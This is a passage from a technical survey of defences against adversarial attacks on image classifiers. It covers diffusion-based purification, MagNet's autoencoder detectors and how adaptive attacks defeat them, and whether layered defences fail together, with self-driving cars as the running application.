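Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although the usual explanation is that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals was 1.08 for the attacked images and 3.64 for the purified ones. Most of the change the purifier adds is random detail that does not push the classifier towards a particular mistake. The size of this change probably explains why BPDA did so badly, since its simplest version assumes that the purifier returns its input more or less unchanged.

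They divide the measured robustness into the protection that remains when the attacker knows exactly which noise the purifier will draw and the protection that comes from the attacker having to guess it.

To isolate the first part, they used the same noise draws for the attack and the test. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% under ordinary PGD to 23.7%. On ImageNet, under a BPDA attack with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They also cite a separate study that measured 16.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a similar rule.

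What remains, they argue, comes from compression. With the noise fixed, two slightly different inputs leave the purifier much closer together than they went in. The compression rate for a small change η is

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

and its average for the standard purifier was 0.231. An attack of 8 brightness steps then has about the effect of one of 2 steps on the bare classifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a change each picture needed before the bare classifier failed, and from this alone predicted a robust accuracy of 27.8%, close to the 23.7% they found. A variant that compressed more, with a rate of 0.195, kept 34.9%, and one with a rate of 0.281 kept only 10.9%. The compression mainly affects changes that do not occur in natural pictures. Changes that resemble natural variation pass through almost untouched, which leaves an opening for attacks that look like ordinary image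 content.

The second part has a geometric explanation. The directions of change that fool a classifier on a given picture form something like a cap on a sphere, centred on the worst direction. Yuezhang and Wei checked this on 1,000 images by gradually turning random changes towards the worst one, and accuracy typically dropped sharply at some angle. When a purifier processes the picture first, each noise draw moves the cap. Attack patterns computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, so a pattern made for one draw usually misses the cap of the next. Averaging with EOT raised the correlation with the best pattern only to 0.17. They therefore regard EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average purifier but the attack is then used on a particular one.

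It is debatable which number a defender should quote. Unpredictable noise is a legitimate secret, like a cryptographic key, and an attacker who cannot predict it faces something closer to the 46% test. But an attacker who knows the random-number generator's seed can predict the noise, and every copy of a car's software might share that seed. An attack that stays in view also gets many chances to succeed, because the noise is redrawn for every frame. The fixed-noise figure is the better guide to what the purifier itself contributes. It is probably still an upper bound, since the same team's EOT attack left 59.3%, well above what Li and colleagues measured with a longer EOT attack.

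*PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier, and the attacker in its main test knows the random seed, so the defence does not depend on secret randomness. However, the attack uses BPDA, the method against which DiffPure appeared most robust.

### Better and faster purifiers

Li and colleagues built the purifier ADBM to address a mismatch in DiffPure. An ordinary diffusion model learns to restore noised clean pictures, but DiffPure gives it noised attacked pictures, which retain a trace of the attack. ADBM continues the model's training with attacked pictures as the starting point and clean pictures as the target. This takes about a tenth of the original training steps and leaves the classifier unchanged. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the full-gradient attack was 47.7% with ADBM, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure in the same five-step set-up. This is a modest improvement, and it came with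 a 0.6-point drop in clean accuracy.

The finding on speed matters more for cars. With DDIM, a denoising routine that adds no new randomness, DiffPure did about as well in one step as in 100. Robust accuracy was 41.41% with one step and 41.21% with 100, and clean accuracy was 91.80% and 93.50%. With the original routine, clean accuracy fell to 17.58% in one step. ADBM kept 45.7% accuracy in one step. Nie and colleagues had measured 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100 graphics processor, a time that grows in proportion to the amount of denoising. Using one step instead of 100 should cut that to about 0.16 seconds, including the classifier.

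NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure does. To avoid losing the object, it pulls the image towards a random point near the input during denoising. An earlier guided purifier pulled towards the input itself, which helped to restore the attack. Its robust accuracy was 22.07% when Li and colleagues tested it, about half of DiffPure's. NADD also has to stop pulling before denoising ends, because its robust accuracy was close to zero without that stop. DiffPIR likewise pulls its output towards the camera frame, which is a reason to doubt its robustness to an adaptive attack.

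Nguyen and colleagues claim a record on ImageNet, based on 512 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The times in the table are for one image on an H100, a data-centre processor much more powerful than anything OpenPilot runs on.

| Purifier | Time per image | Distance covered at 100 km/h | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.13 s | 115 m | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | 46.98 s | 1,305 m | 42.15% |
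| NADD | 1.08 s | 30 m | 44.23% |

The speed-up is solid, although these timings make NADD about 43 times faster than Lee and Kim's purifier, not the 47 times the paper reports. The accuracy record is less convincing, because Nguyen and colleagues took the two older figures from earlier papers and label all three as AutoAttack results, whereas Räber and colleagues list the same two as PGD results. This matters because AutoAttack seems to be the weaker attack on random defences. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with EOT.

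The length of the attack is another concern. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 but report only 20 for ImageNet. Räber and colleagues attacked a compression-based purifier on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400. They also ran a small test on Lee and Kim's purifier, which had previously been tested only against the attack that broke DiffPure, and its accuracy dropped to around 20% at 8/255. That purifier took more than 36 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, which helps explain why so few people have attacked it thoroughly.

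It is also unclear where NADD's gain comes from. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks, yet they also say that the method does not rely on hiding gradients. In Yuezhang and Wei's terms, the conjecture describes protection that depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. A fixed-noise test would show how much of the gain remains without that protection. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work.

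Such shortcuts in testing remain common. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) re-tested a guided purifier that takes 36 denoising steps per round. Computing full gradients was infeasible, so the attack used a surrogate with 6 steps.

*DBLP* (2025) reports the shortest time, 0.2 seconds per image, by training a fast model to do in very few steps what a diffusion model does in many. According to the paper, this makes real-time purification feasible. For OpenPilot, 0.2 seconds is four camera frames, or 5.6 m of travel at 100 km/h. That delay may be tolerable for reading signs, but it is long for estimating the distance to a braking car.

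### What one reconstruction step gains and loses

Purification is attractive in practice because it requires no changes to the rest of the system. There is no threshold to tune and no false alarm to handle, and the driving software gets a label for every frame. The perception model doesn't need retraining either. Li and colleagues took an ADBM purifier trained with one classifier and used it with two others, where it was about as robust as purifiers trained for those classifiers.

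Purifiers also do very well against attackers who have no access to their internals. On photographs of house numbers, ADBM averaged 93.21% accuracy under three query-based attacks and one transfer attack, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images. The best adversarially trained model averaged 81.38%. This result is the more relevant one when the attacker is a vandal without access to the car's software.

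The main drawback of a purifier is that it reduces accuracy in ordinary driving, because it alters every frame, attacked or not. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, the classifier alone got 97.02% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones, while five-step DiffPure got 92.5% and 42.2%. If every error counts the same, DiffPure reduces total errors only when more than about one image in ten is under attack. On a real road the share would be far smaller. An error during an attack may be much more dangerous than a random one, but the rarity of attacks is still a reason to run a purifier only after an alarm. Classification also tolerates purification better than distance estimation does, because purified images preserve the kind of object better than the exact details needed to estimate distance.

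Failed purification is also hard to detect. With too much noise, the denoiser can return a convincing picture of the wrong class, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as the central problem of the method. When purification fails under attack, the classifier likewise receives a natural-looking image and labels it as usual, so the driving software has no signal that this frame is in the half where the attack succeeded.

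Because the purifier is random, purifying the same frame several times could provide a warning. If the classifier outputs "stop sign" on some runs and "speed limit" on others, something is wrong with the frame. *Divide and Conquer* describes a purifier that already runs several times and lets the classifier vote, but the vote always produces a label, even when the runs disagree. Withholding the label in those cases would turn purification into a layered defence, though it would take several times as much computation as purifying once. The attacker would then look for a pattern that produces the same wrong label on every run.

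## MagNet: detection, rejection and reconstruction in sequence

A layered defence can compare an image with its own reconstruction instead of comparing several runs of a purifier. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) rejects an image if the reconstruction is a poor copy or changes the classifier's output too much. Otherwise, it passes the reconstruction to the classifier. MagNet scored well against static attacks, but within months two other researchers had fooled it almost every time, using perturbations 37% to 50% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

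### Rejecting distant inputs and repairing close ones

Nearly all possible combinations of pixel values look like static. Real pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and researchers often imagine this part as a thin, curved surface called a manifold. Meng and Chen argue that an attacked image can mislead a classifier in two ways. The image may lie far from the manifold, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives an image with no digit in it but still has to answer with a digit. The remedy is to let the system reject such images. Or the image may lie just off the manifold, where the classifier generalises badly, and moving it back should help.

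MagNet does both jobs with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted internal description. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on ordinary images, so the networks should copy those well and unusual ones badly. The size of the copying error indicates how far the input lies from the surface, and the copy serves as the repaired image. Training requires no attacked images and leaves the classifier unchanged.

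In practice, MagNet only mildly restricts its autoencoders from copying their input. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one of the autoencoders compresses 784 pixels into 588 numbers. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder does not compress the image, so only the random noise added during training makes it less likely to learn to copy everything, including an attack.

### The two kinds of detector

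The reconstruction error of an image x is

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's copy. With p = 1, every pixel difference counts in proportion to its size, while a higher p gives more weight to the largest differences. The MNIST version has one detector with p = 1 and another with p = 2. The CIFAR-10 version uses only p = 1.

Some attacked images have a small reconstruction error. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's output can still change a lot between such an image and its copy, so they added detectors that measure this change. If P is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the image and Q is the list for the copy, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

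JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

with M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/M(i)). It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they separate.

When a classifier is very confident, the divergence can be almost zero even if the raw scores for the image and the copy differ a lot. For example, if one class leads by 20 points for the image and by 8 points for the copy, both leads give a probability above 99.9%. Meng and Chen therefore divide the raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 10 and only two classes, the probabilities become 88% and 69%, and the divergence rises from about 0.0001 to 0.028. The CIFAR-10 version has one such detector with T = 10 and one with T = 40.

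MagNet sets each detector's threshold from a permitted false alarm rate. On MNIST, Meng and Chen allowed each detector to flag five of 5,000 ordinary validation images, or 0.1%. (They describe choosing the highest threshold that meets the limit, but they must mean the lowest, since raising a threshold only reduces false alarms.) On CIFAR-10 they allowed 0.5% for reconstruction error and 1% for each divergence detector, or up to 2.5% in total. This method controls false alarms without using any attacked images, so it doesn't measure how many attacks will get through. Even a 0.1% rate would allow more than one false alarm a minute at OpenPilot's 20 frames a second.

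### One picture through the sequence

Suppose that an attacker alters a photograph of a ship so that the classifier labels it "plane". The CIFAR-10 version of MagNet processes it as follows:

1. An autoencoder copies the picture. If the reconstruction error is above its threshold, MagNet rejects the picture.
2. The classifier scores both the picture and the copy. If the divergence at either temperature is above its threshold, MagNet rejects the picture.
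3. If no detector has raised an alarm, MagNet discards the original picture and outputs the classifier's label for a reconstructed copy.

The outcome depends on how strongly the attack pushes towards "plane". The table uses invented scores for three versions of the attack, all of which pass the reconstruction-error check. It covers only two classes and the T = 10 detector, whose threshold is assumed to be 0.02.

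| Lead of "plane" in the picture | Lead of "plane" in the copy | Divergence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.011 | accepted and labelled "ship" |
| 10 | 2 | 0.018 | accepted and labelled "plane" |
| 20 | 8 | 0.028 | rejected |

Reconstruction corrects the weak attack and detection stops the strong one, but the medium attack gets past both. Meng and Chen found the same pattern when they tested MagNet against the C&W attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and a confidence setting determines by how much the wrong class must lead. On CIFAR-10, MagNet's score dipped at medium confidence, where reconstruction had begun to fail but the detectors were not yet effective. Meng and Chen call this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker, although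 the score stayed above 80% throughout.

### The reported scores

On unattacked MNIST digits, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, which means about 40% more errors in ordinary use, although Meng and Chen call the reduction small. False alarms can account for roughly 2.5 of the 3.8 percentage points, so reconstruction must have caused most of the rest by distorting images that the classifier would have recognised.

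Against static attacks on MNIST, MagNet scored at least 99% in nine of ten tests and 92.0% in the other. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as percentages. The iterative attack is closely related to PGD.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 86.8 |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.050 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative, 0.010 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterative, L2 size 0.25 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
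| Iterative, L2 size 0.50 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| C&W, L2 version | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| C&W, L0 version | 0.0 | 77.5 |

MagNet scores higher under several attacks than on ordinary images because Meng and Chen (section 3.2) count rejection as correct for attacked images but not for ordinary ones. Doubling the L2 perturbation raises the score by seven points, since larger perturbations are easier to detect and so produce more rejections.

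This scoring rule is reasonable if rejection does no harm, as when a website asks a user to upload another photograph. But a score of 100% does not show how often MagNet would recognise a stop sign, and a rejection might be enough for an attacker who only wants a car to miss the sign.

The combined score also does not show which layer stopped the attacks. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) tested MagNet's detection alone on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. It flagged 72% of C&W attacks and 55% of fast-gradient attacks but none of the PGD attacks. MagNet's 96.0% against an iterative attack of about that size would then have come almost entirely from reconstruction. That fits the design, which relies on the autoencoder to correct small changes. However, Li and Shoukry were comparing MagNet with their own detector, and their copy of MagNet may have been weaker than the original.

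### Secret autoencoders

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand a white-box attacker, who can treat the detectors, autoencoder and classifier as one composite classifier and attack it with the same methods as the original. Adversarial examples exist for the composite as long as it sometimes disagrees with human judgement. When Meng and Chen ran the C&W attack through the reconstruction step, every attack succeeded.

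The same argument applies to any layered defence, because the whole sequence is still a function from an image to a label or a refusal. Layers may still be useful, because an attack on the whole sequence might require a much larger change to the image than an attack on the classifier alone.

Meng and Chen instead relied on secrecy, by analogy with cryptographic keys. They trained eight autoencoders of the same design together, using the loss

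L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average copy)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. The first sum rewards accurate copies, and the subtracted sum rewards autoencoders whose copies differ from the average of all eight autoencoders' copies. MagNet then picks one of the eight at random for each use. In this grey-box test, the attacker knew the design but not which autoencoder would run.

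An attack computed for one autoencoder almost always succeeded against it, but accuracy stayed above 90% when MagNet used any of the other seven. When MagNet chose among the eight at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, about what one would expect if the attacker had a one-in-eight chance of guessing right. If MagNet made a new choice for every camera frame, an attack that stayed in view for ten frames would have about a 74% chance of meeting the autoencoder it was built for at least once.

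The test also favoured the defence. The standard C&W attack could not handle separate detectors, so Meng and Chen removed them from MagNet. They then set the attack's confidence to zero, because they thought high-confidence attacks would be unfair without the detectors. Low-confidence attacks are the least likely to transfer between models. Each attack also targeted a single autoencoder, even though Meng and Chen had pointed out that an attacker would try to fool all the autoencoders at once.

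### Attacking many copies at once

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran that stronger test, with the detectors included. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled all of them. They then tried the images on a separately trained MagNet with 16 autoencoders that the attack had never used. The search minimised

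‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The classifier term is

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max over i ≠ t of Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

Here Rⱼ is the j-th copied reconstruction step, Z gives the classifier's raw scores, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The term falls as t overtakes the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by the confidence margin κ, which was 1. The detector term is

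ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

where Dⱼ is the score of the j-th copied detector and τⱼ is its threshold. It is zero when no copied detector raises an alarm. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, allowing 1% false alarms instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the real ones as well.

The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 size of the change to an image rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the increase is from about 1.4 to 2.1 brightness steps per colour value. Each attack aimed for a wrong label chosen at random in advance, which is harder than causing a mistake of any kind.

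These results undermine both of MagNet's protections. Adding a detector adds a term to the sum the attacker minimises, and one search can reduce all the terms together. Keeping the parameters secret helps little if autoencoders trained on similar data for the same task make similar mistakes. Carlini and Wagner do not say whether their 16 autoencoders had the extra training that makes copies differ, so greater diversity might have helped somewhat. They recommend that anyone claiming grey-box security test it with attacks built on a copy of the defence.

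Extra terms can still make the search harder. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that the gradients for the classifier and the detector often point in opposite directions, so a step that helps to fool one undoes progress against the other. It proposes removing from each step the part that would affect the other goal. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports a similar conflict when an attack has to fool a classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. No weighting of the two goals matched an ordinary white-box attack. The extra requirement made the attack weaker, but the attack combined the goals in a plain weighted sum, the method most likely to fail when gradients conflict. A layered defence can therefore look robust in a test simply because the search got stuck.

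### A one-step reconstructor for comparison

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a single-stage defence that has no detector and so rejects nothing. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trained a generator network to turn attacked images back into clean ones, and a discriminator network to tell the generator's output from real clean images. The generator's loss weighted pixel differences from the clean original at 0.7 and fooling the discriminator at 0.3. Unlike MagNet, APE-GAN needs attacked images for training, which Shen and colleagues made with the fast gradient sign method.

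It raised the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures only slightly, from 9.9% to 10.3%. Under the L2 version of the C&W attack, it reduced the error rate from 100% to 30.5% on CIFAR-10 and to 1.5% on MNIST. Shen and colleagues describe these as white-box attacks, but the attacker knew only the classifier, which makes them static attacks in the terms used for MagNet.

Carlini and Wagner included the generator in the attack's calculation and changed nothing else. The attack then succeeded every time.

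| Defence | Attacker's knowledge | Dataset | Size of change without defence | With defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | grey-box | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | grey-box | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | white-box | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | white-box | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that all the defences they tested, including a third defence based on training with noise, raised the change an attack requires by about 30%. This is a loose summary, since the figures range from 6% to 67%. The layered defence forced the attacker to make a larger change than the one-step defence did on MNIST, but a smaller one on CIFAR-10.

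The comparison is only suggestive. The changes needed to fool the undefended classifiers differ in size, so the two classifiers were not equally easy to fool. The attackers' knowledge differed too. The attack on APE-GAN could stop as soon as the real system failed, but the attack on MagNet had to fool 32 copies with a margin to spare, in the hope that the result would transfer, which probably made the changes larger than necessary. A white-box attack on MagNet would probably need smaller changes, so the table may overstate the strength of the layered design.

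APE-GAN's failure also shows how an attacker can use a repair step to distort an image further. The attacked images were on average 4.3 from the originals, and the repaired images were 5.8 away. (Neither number matches the average sizes in the table, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain the scale, so only the increase is informative.) Faint lines in the attacked images became more pronounced after reconstruction. The generator had learned to undo fast-gradient patterns, but the attack found patterns that the generator amplified instead. Unlike DiffPure, APE-GAN has no randomness, so the attacker can predict exactly what it will add.

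### Attackers who have never heard of MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attacker at least knew that MagNet was there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, got past it with static attacks computed on the bare classifier. They used EAD, a variant of the C&W attack that minimises

c · f(x) + ‖x − x₀‖₂² + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁

where x₀ is the original picture and f is the classifier loss. The last term penalises the sum of all the changes. After each step, the search resets any pixel that has changed by less than β to its original value and shrinks larger changes by β. This concentrates the attack on the pixels that matter most.

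About 90% of these attacks got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the C&W attack. The attacks worked best at a confidence of 15, which on MNIST is in the middle of the dip between reconstruction and detection. So an attacker could find the gap between the layers by trying a few settings, without knowing that the layers existed.

Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's original results and had to test a version they had trained themselves, which is one reason for caution. Their C&W attack succeeded far more often on CIFAR-10 than Meng and Chen's had, so their MagNet was probably weaker. The distortions they list for MNIST also cannot all be right, because several L1 norms are smaller than the L2 norms of the same perturbations, which is impossible if both use the same scale.

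They also tested whether a stronger MagNet would do better. The original MNIST version had no divergence detectors, so they added two. Separately, they increased the number of filters in the autoencoders from 3 to 256.

| MagNet on MNIST | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Highest EAD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| Two more detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| Larger autoencoders | 99.24% | 94.3% |
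| Both changes | 97.55% | 66.3% |

The added detectors helped against an attacker who was not trying to evade them, although more than half of the attacks still succeeded. They also raised the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.87% to 2.25%. Larger autoencoders performed slightly worse, perhaps because a network that copies its input more faithfully also preserves more of the attack.

### Later uses of autoencoders

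*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors like MagNet's as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass, but the basic ideas remain in use. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares a voice-recognition score before and after purification and sets the threshold from a permitted false alarm rate, much as MagNet does. The check worked well with most purifiers against 50-step PGD attacks. An attacker who also tried to keep the two scores close would be a harder test.

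Autoencoders have worked less well in front of object detectors. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, put a small autoencoder before YOLOv5 and tested it on 999 pictures containing vehicles. The attack was a computer-generated texture made without gradients. It cut the detector's mAP, averaged over several levels of required overlap, from 0.289 to 0.164. Reconstruction raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. When a box had to overlap the true one by at least 75%, reconstruction lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160, probably because the autoencoder blurred the edges of the vehicles. A larger network might do better.

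Repairing only flagged images would leave the rest unchanged, but it makes false alarms more harmful. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) combines a detector with a repair step that attacks each flagged image again to push it back to its original class. If the detector wrongly flags a clean image, this step pushes it into a wrong class. In three of four set-ups on CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flagged about 14% of clean images.

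A reconstruction-error detector also gives attackers a new target, because they can trigger it deliberately. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image is AI-generated. Barely visible changes of 1 to 10 brightness steps raised the error enough to make many fakes pass as real, and the attack also worked on autoencoders it had not targeted. MagNet rejects images with a high error, so a similar attack could make it discard an image of an ordinary road sign that the classifier alone would have read correctly. MagNet's scoring rule would count every such rejection as a successful defence. However, Demchenko and colleagues used different autoencoders and a different measure of error, and nobody appears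 to have tried this attack on MagNet.

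## Combining weak defences: do the layers fail together?

When Lu and colleagues added two detectors to MagNet, the success rate of a static attack on handwritten digits fell from about 90% to 56%. The improvement should be much larger according to the usual argument for adding layers. If an attack gets past each of three layers 10% of the time, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all three 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or once in a thousand tries.

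The argument also works for models that vote. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies groups of models that do the same task about equally well. It proves that if the models fail independently, the chance of an attack fooling a majority falls exponentially with the number of models. If each model fails 10% of the time, a majority vote among three models fails 2.8% of the time, and a vote among eleven fails only 0.03% of the time.

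Everything depends on the word "independently". The general rule for three layers A, B and C is

P(all evaded) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given that the attack has already evaded". If the same 10% of attacks evade every layer, the last two factors equal 1 and three layers stop no more than one does.

The 10% figure is also limited, because it describes how often layers fail on a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for an input on which every layer fails, and needs only one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which deals with safeguards for language models, describes a related problem. If the attacker optimises against each safeguard separately, the failures are measured on different inputs, so the usual overlap statistics no longer mean the same thing. Failure rates from separate attacks therefore can't simply be multiplied.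 A more useful measure is how much larger a change the attacker needs to defeat the whole combination than to defeat its strongest layer alone.

### Three combinations from 2017

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defences to see whether their layers fail together. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about each defence. They took 100 random test images, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for the smallest L2 change to each remaining image that would defeat the defence.

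The first defence was Xu, Evans and Qi's feature squeezing, which runs the same classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It adds up the absolute differences between each pair of class probability lists and rejects the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold. If the classifier gives 90% to "seven" and 10% to "one" for the original but the reverse for the smoothed copy, the total is 1.6, far above the threshold of 0.3076 that He and colleagues used. The two filters are meant to complement each other, since rounding colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% detection accuracy against two static attacks.

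Rounding destroys the gradient, so He and colleagues attacked it indirectly. They searched for adversarial images using the ordinary classifier, checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and restarted from several random points. Smoothing was easier to attack because they could include the filter in the gradient calculation. Against the combined detector, they followed the gradients of the original and smoothed branches together and kept only images whose score, including the rounded branch, stayed below the threshold. They succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

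| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone (2×2 filter) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour rounding alone (1 bit, 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination forced the attacker to make a change about 3.4 times as large as before. Spread evenly over the digit, the change rose from 13 to 43 brightness steps per pixel. He and colleagues call this very small, which somewhat understates it. Colour rounding alone accounts for most of the increase, since the combination required a change only 23% larger than rounding did. Handwritten digits are already nearly black and white, so a defender can round them to one bit without losing much.

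In the CIFAR-10 column, the attack on the combination needed a smaller average change (0.601) than the attack on rounding alone (0.945). An image that passes the combined detector must get nearly the same probabilities with and without rounding, so it will almost always fool the rounded classifier too. The smallest change that defeats rounding alone therefore can't be much above 0.601 on average, and 0.945 must be an overestimate. Both figures are upper bounds from different searches, so the true minimum for either could be lower still. The search against rounding had no gradient that took the defence into account, while the search against the combination also used the smoothed branch, which may have steered it towards broader patterns that survive rounding better.

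Abbasi and Gagné based the second defence, specialists+1, on the observation that attacks tend to push each digit towards a few particular wrong digits. For each of the ten digits, one specialist network learns only the digits most often confused with it under fast-gradient attacks, and another learns the remaining digits. A generalist learns all ten. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit agree on it, the system outputs that digit. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and low agreement marks the input as suspicious.

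Each digit belongs to exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs, so an attacker who wants unanimous agreement has to fool eleven networks at once. He et al. added up the losses of all eleven in one search, much as Carlini and Wagner did with their copies of MagNet's autoencoders. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average change of 2.50, 81.2% more than for a single classifier. That increase may overstate the benefit of the defence. It implies a baseline of 1.38, the same as in the squeezing experiment, where any wrong digit apparently counted as success. The attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen wrong digit, which is harder. In the 33 cases where that target was a digit commonly confused with the true one, the average change was only 1.86, although the specialists were supposed to catch those mistakes.

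For the third test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong's is a separate network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Metzen's is trained for the same task but takes its input from the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Feinman's estimates how closely the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer resembles the activity that clean images produce. The combined system rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it as attacked.

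A rule of this kind is easy to fold into a single target. Let D(x) be the highest of the three detector scores, so that it is positive when at least one detector objects. He and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class, "attacked", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · (highest ordinary class score)

The enlarged classifier chooses this class whenever D(x) is above zero, so any standard attack that makes it choose a different wrong class has evaded all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the average change an attack needed rose from 0.11 without the detectors to 0.18 with them, or from about half a brightness step per colour value to 0.8 of a step. The undefended figure differs from the one in the table because the experiments used different classifiers. According to He and colleagues, 0.18 is only slightly more than the strongest of the three detectors requires by itself.

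The rule also increases false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of clean images would together flag up to 3%, and nearly that many if they were independent. Independence therefore makes a combination harder to evade but also more likely to reject clean images.

### How one attack passes several detectors

To find out why the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues built attacks against each detector separately and then tested them on the other two. The table gives the percentage of attacks that evaded detection.

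| Attack built to evade | Passes Gong's | Passes Metzen's | Passes Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Metzen's | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Feinman's | 21 | 18 | 100 |

Images built to evade Metzen's detector all pass it, but Gong's detector catches 49% of them and Feinman's catches 8%. Together, those two stop between 49%, if Feinman's catches only images that Gong's also catches, and 57%, if they catch entirely different images. So between 43% and 51% of the attacks pass all three detectors, even though the attacker tried to evade only Metzen's. The same calculation gives 39% to 43% for attacks built on Gong's detector, and at most 18% for those built on Feinman's. Each figure comes from no more than 100 images, so the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points.

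The diagonal of the table undermines the independence argument more than the other entries do. An attacker with full knowledge evaded every detector 100% of the time, so the 10% figure that the argument multiplies did not apply to any of them.

Attacks designed to fool either of the other two detectors nearly always fool Feinman's as well, but attacks designed to fool Feinman's seldom fool the others. Adding Feinman's detector to a system that already has Metzen's stops only 8% of the attacks designed to fool Metzen's. The strength of a combination therefore depends less on the number of layers than on how many of the attacks that beat the strongest layer each further layer would stop.

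### How one attack passes eight purifiers

Those detectors are old, and none did well even alone. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in purifiers, including recent ones. They computed attacks through a single diffusion purifier that takes three denoising steps, then tested the resulting images, unchanged, on eight other purifiers. The perturbation budget was 4/255. Each image took 40 PGD steps with five noise draws per step, which ran for about 2.3 minutes.

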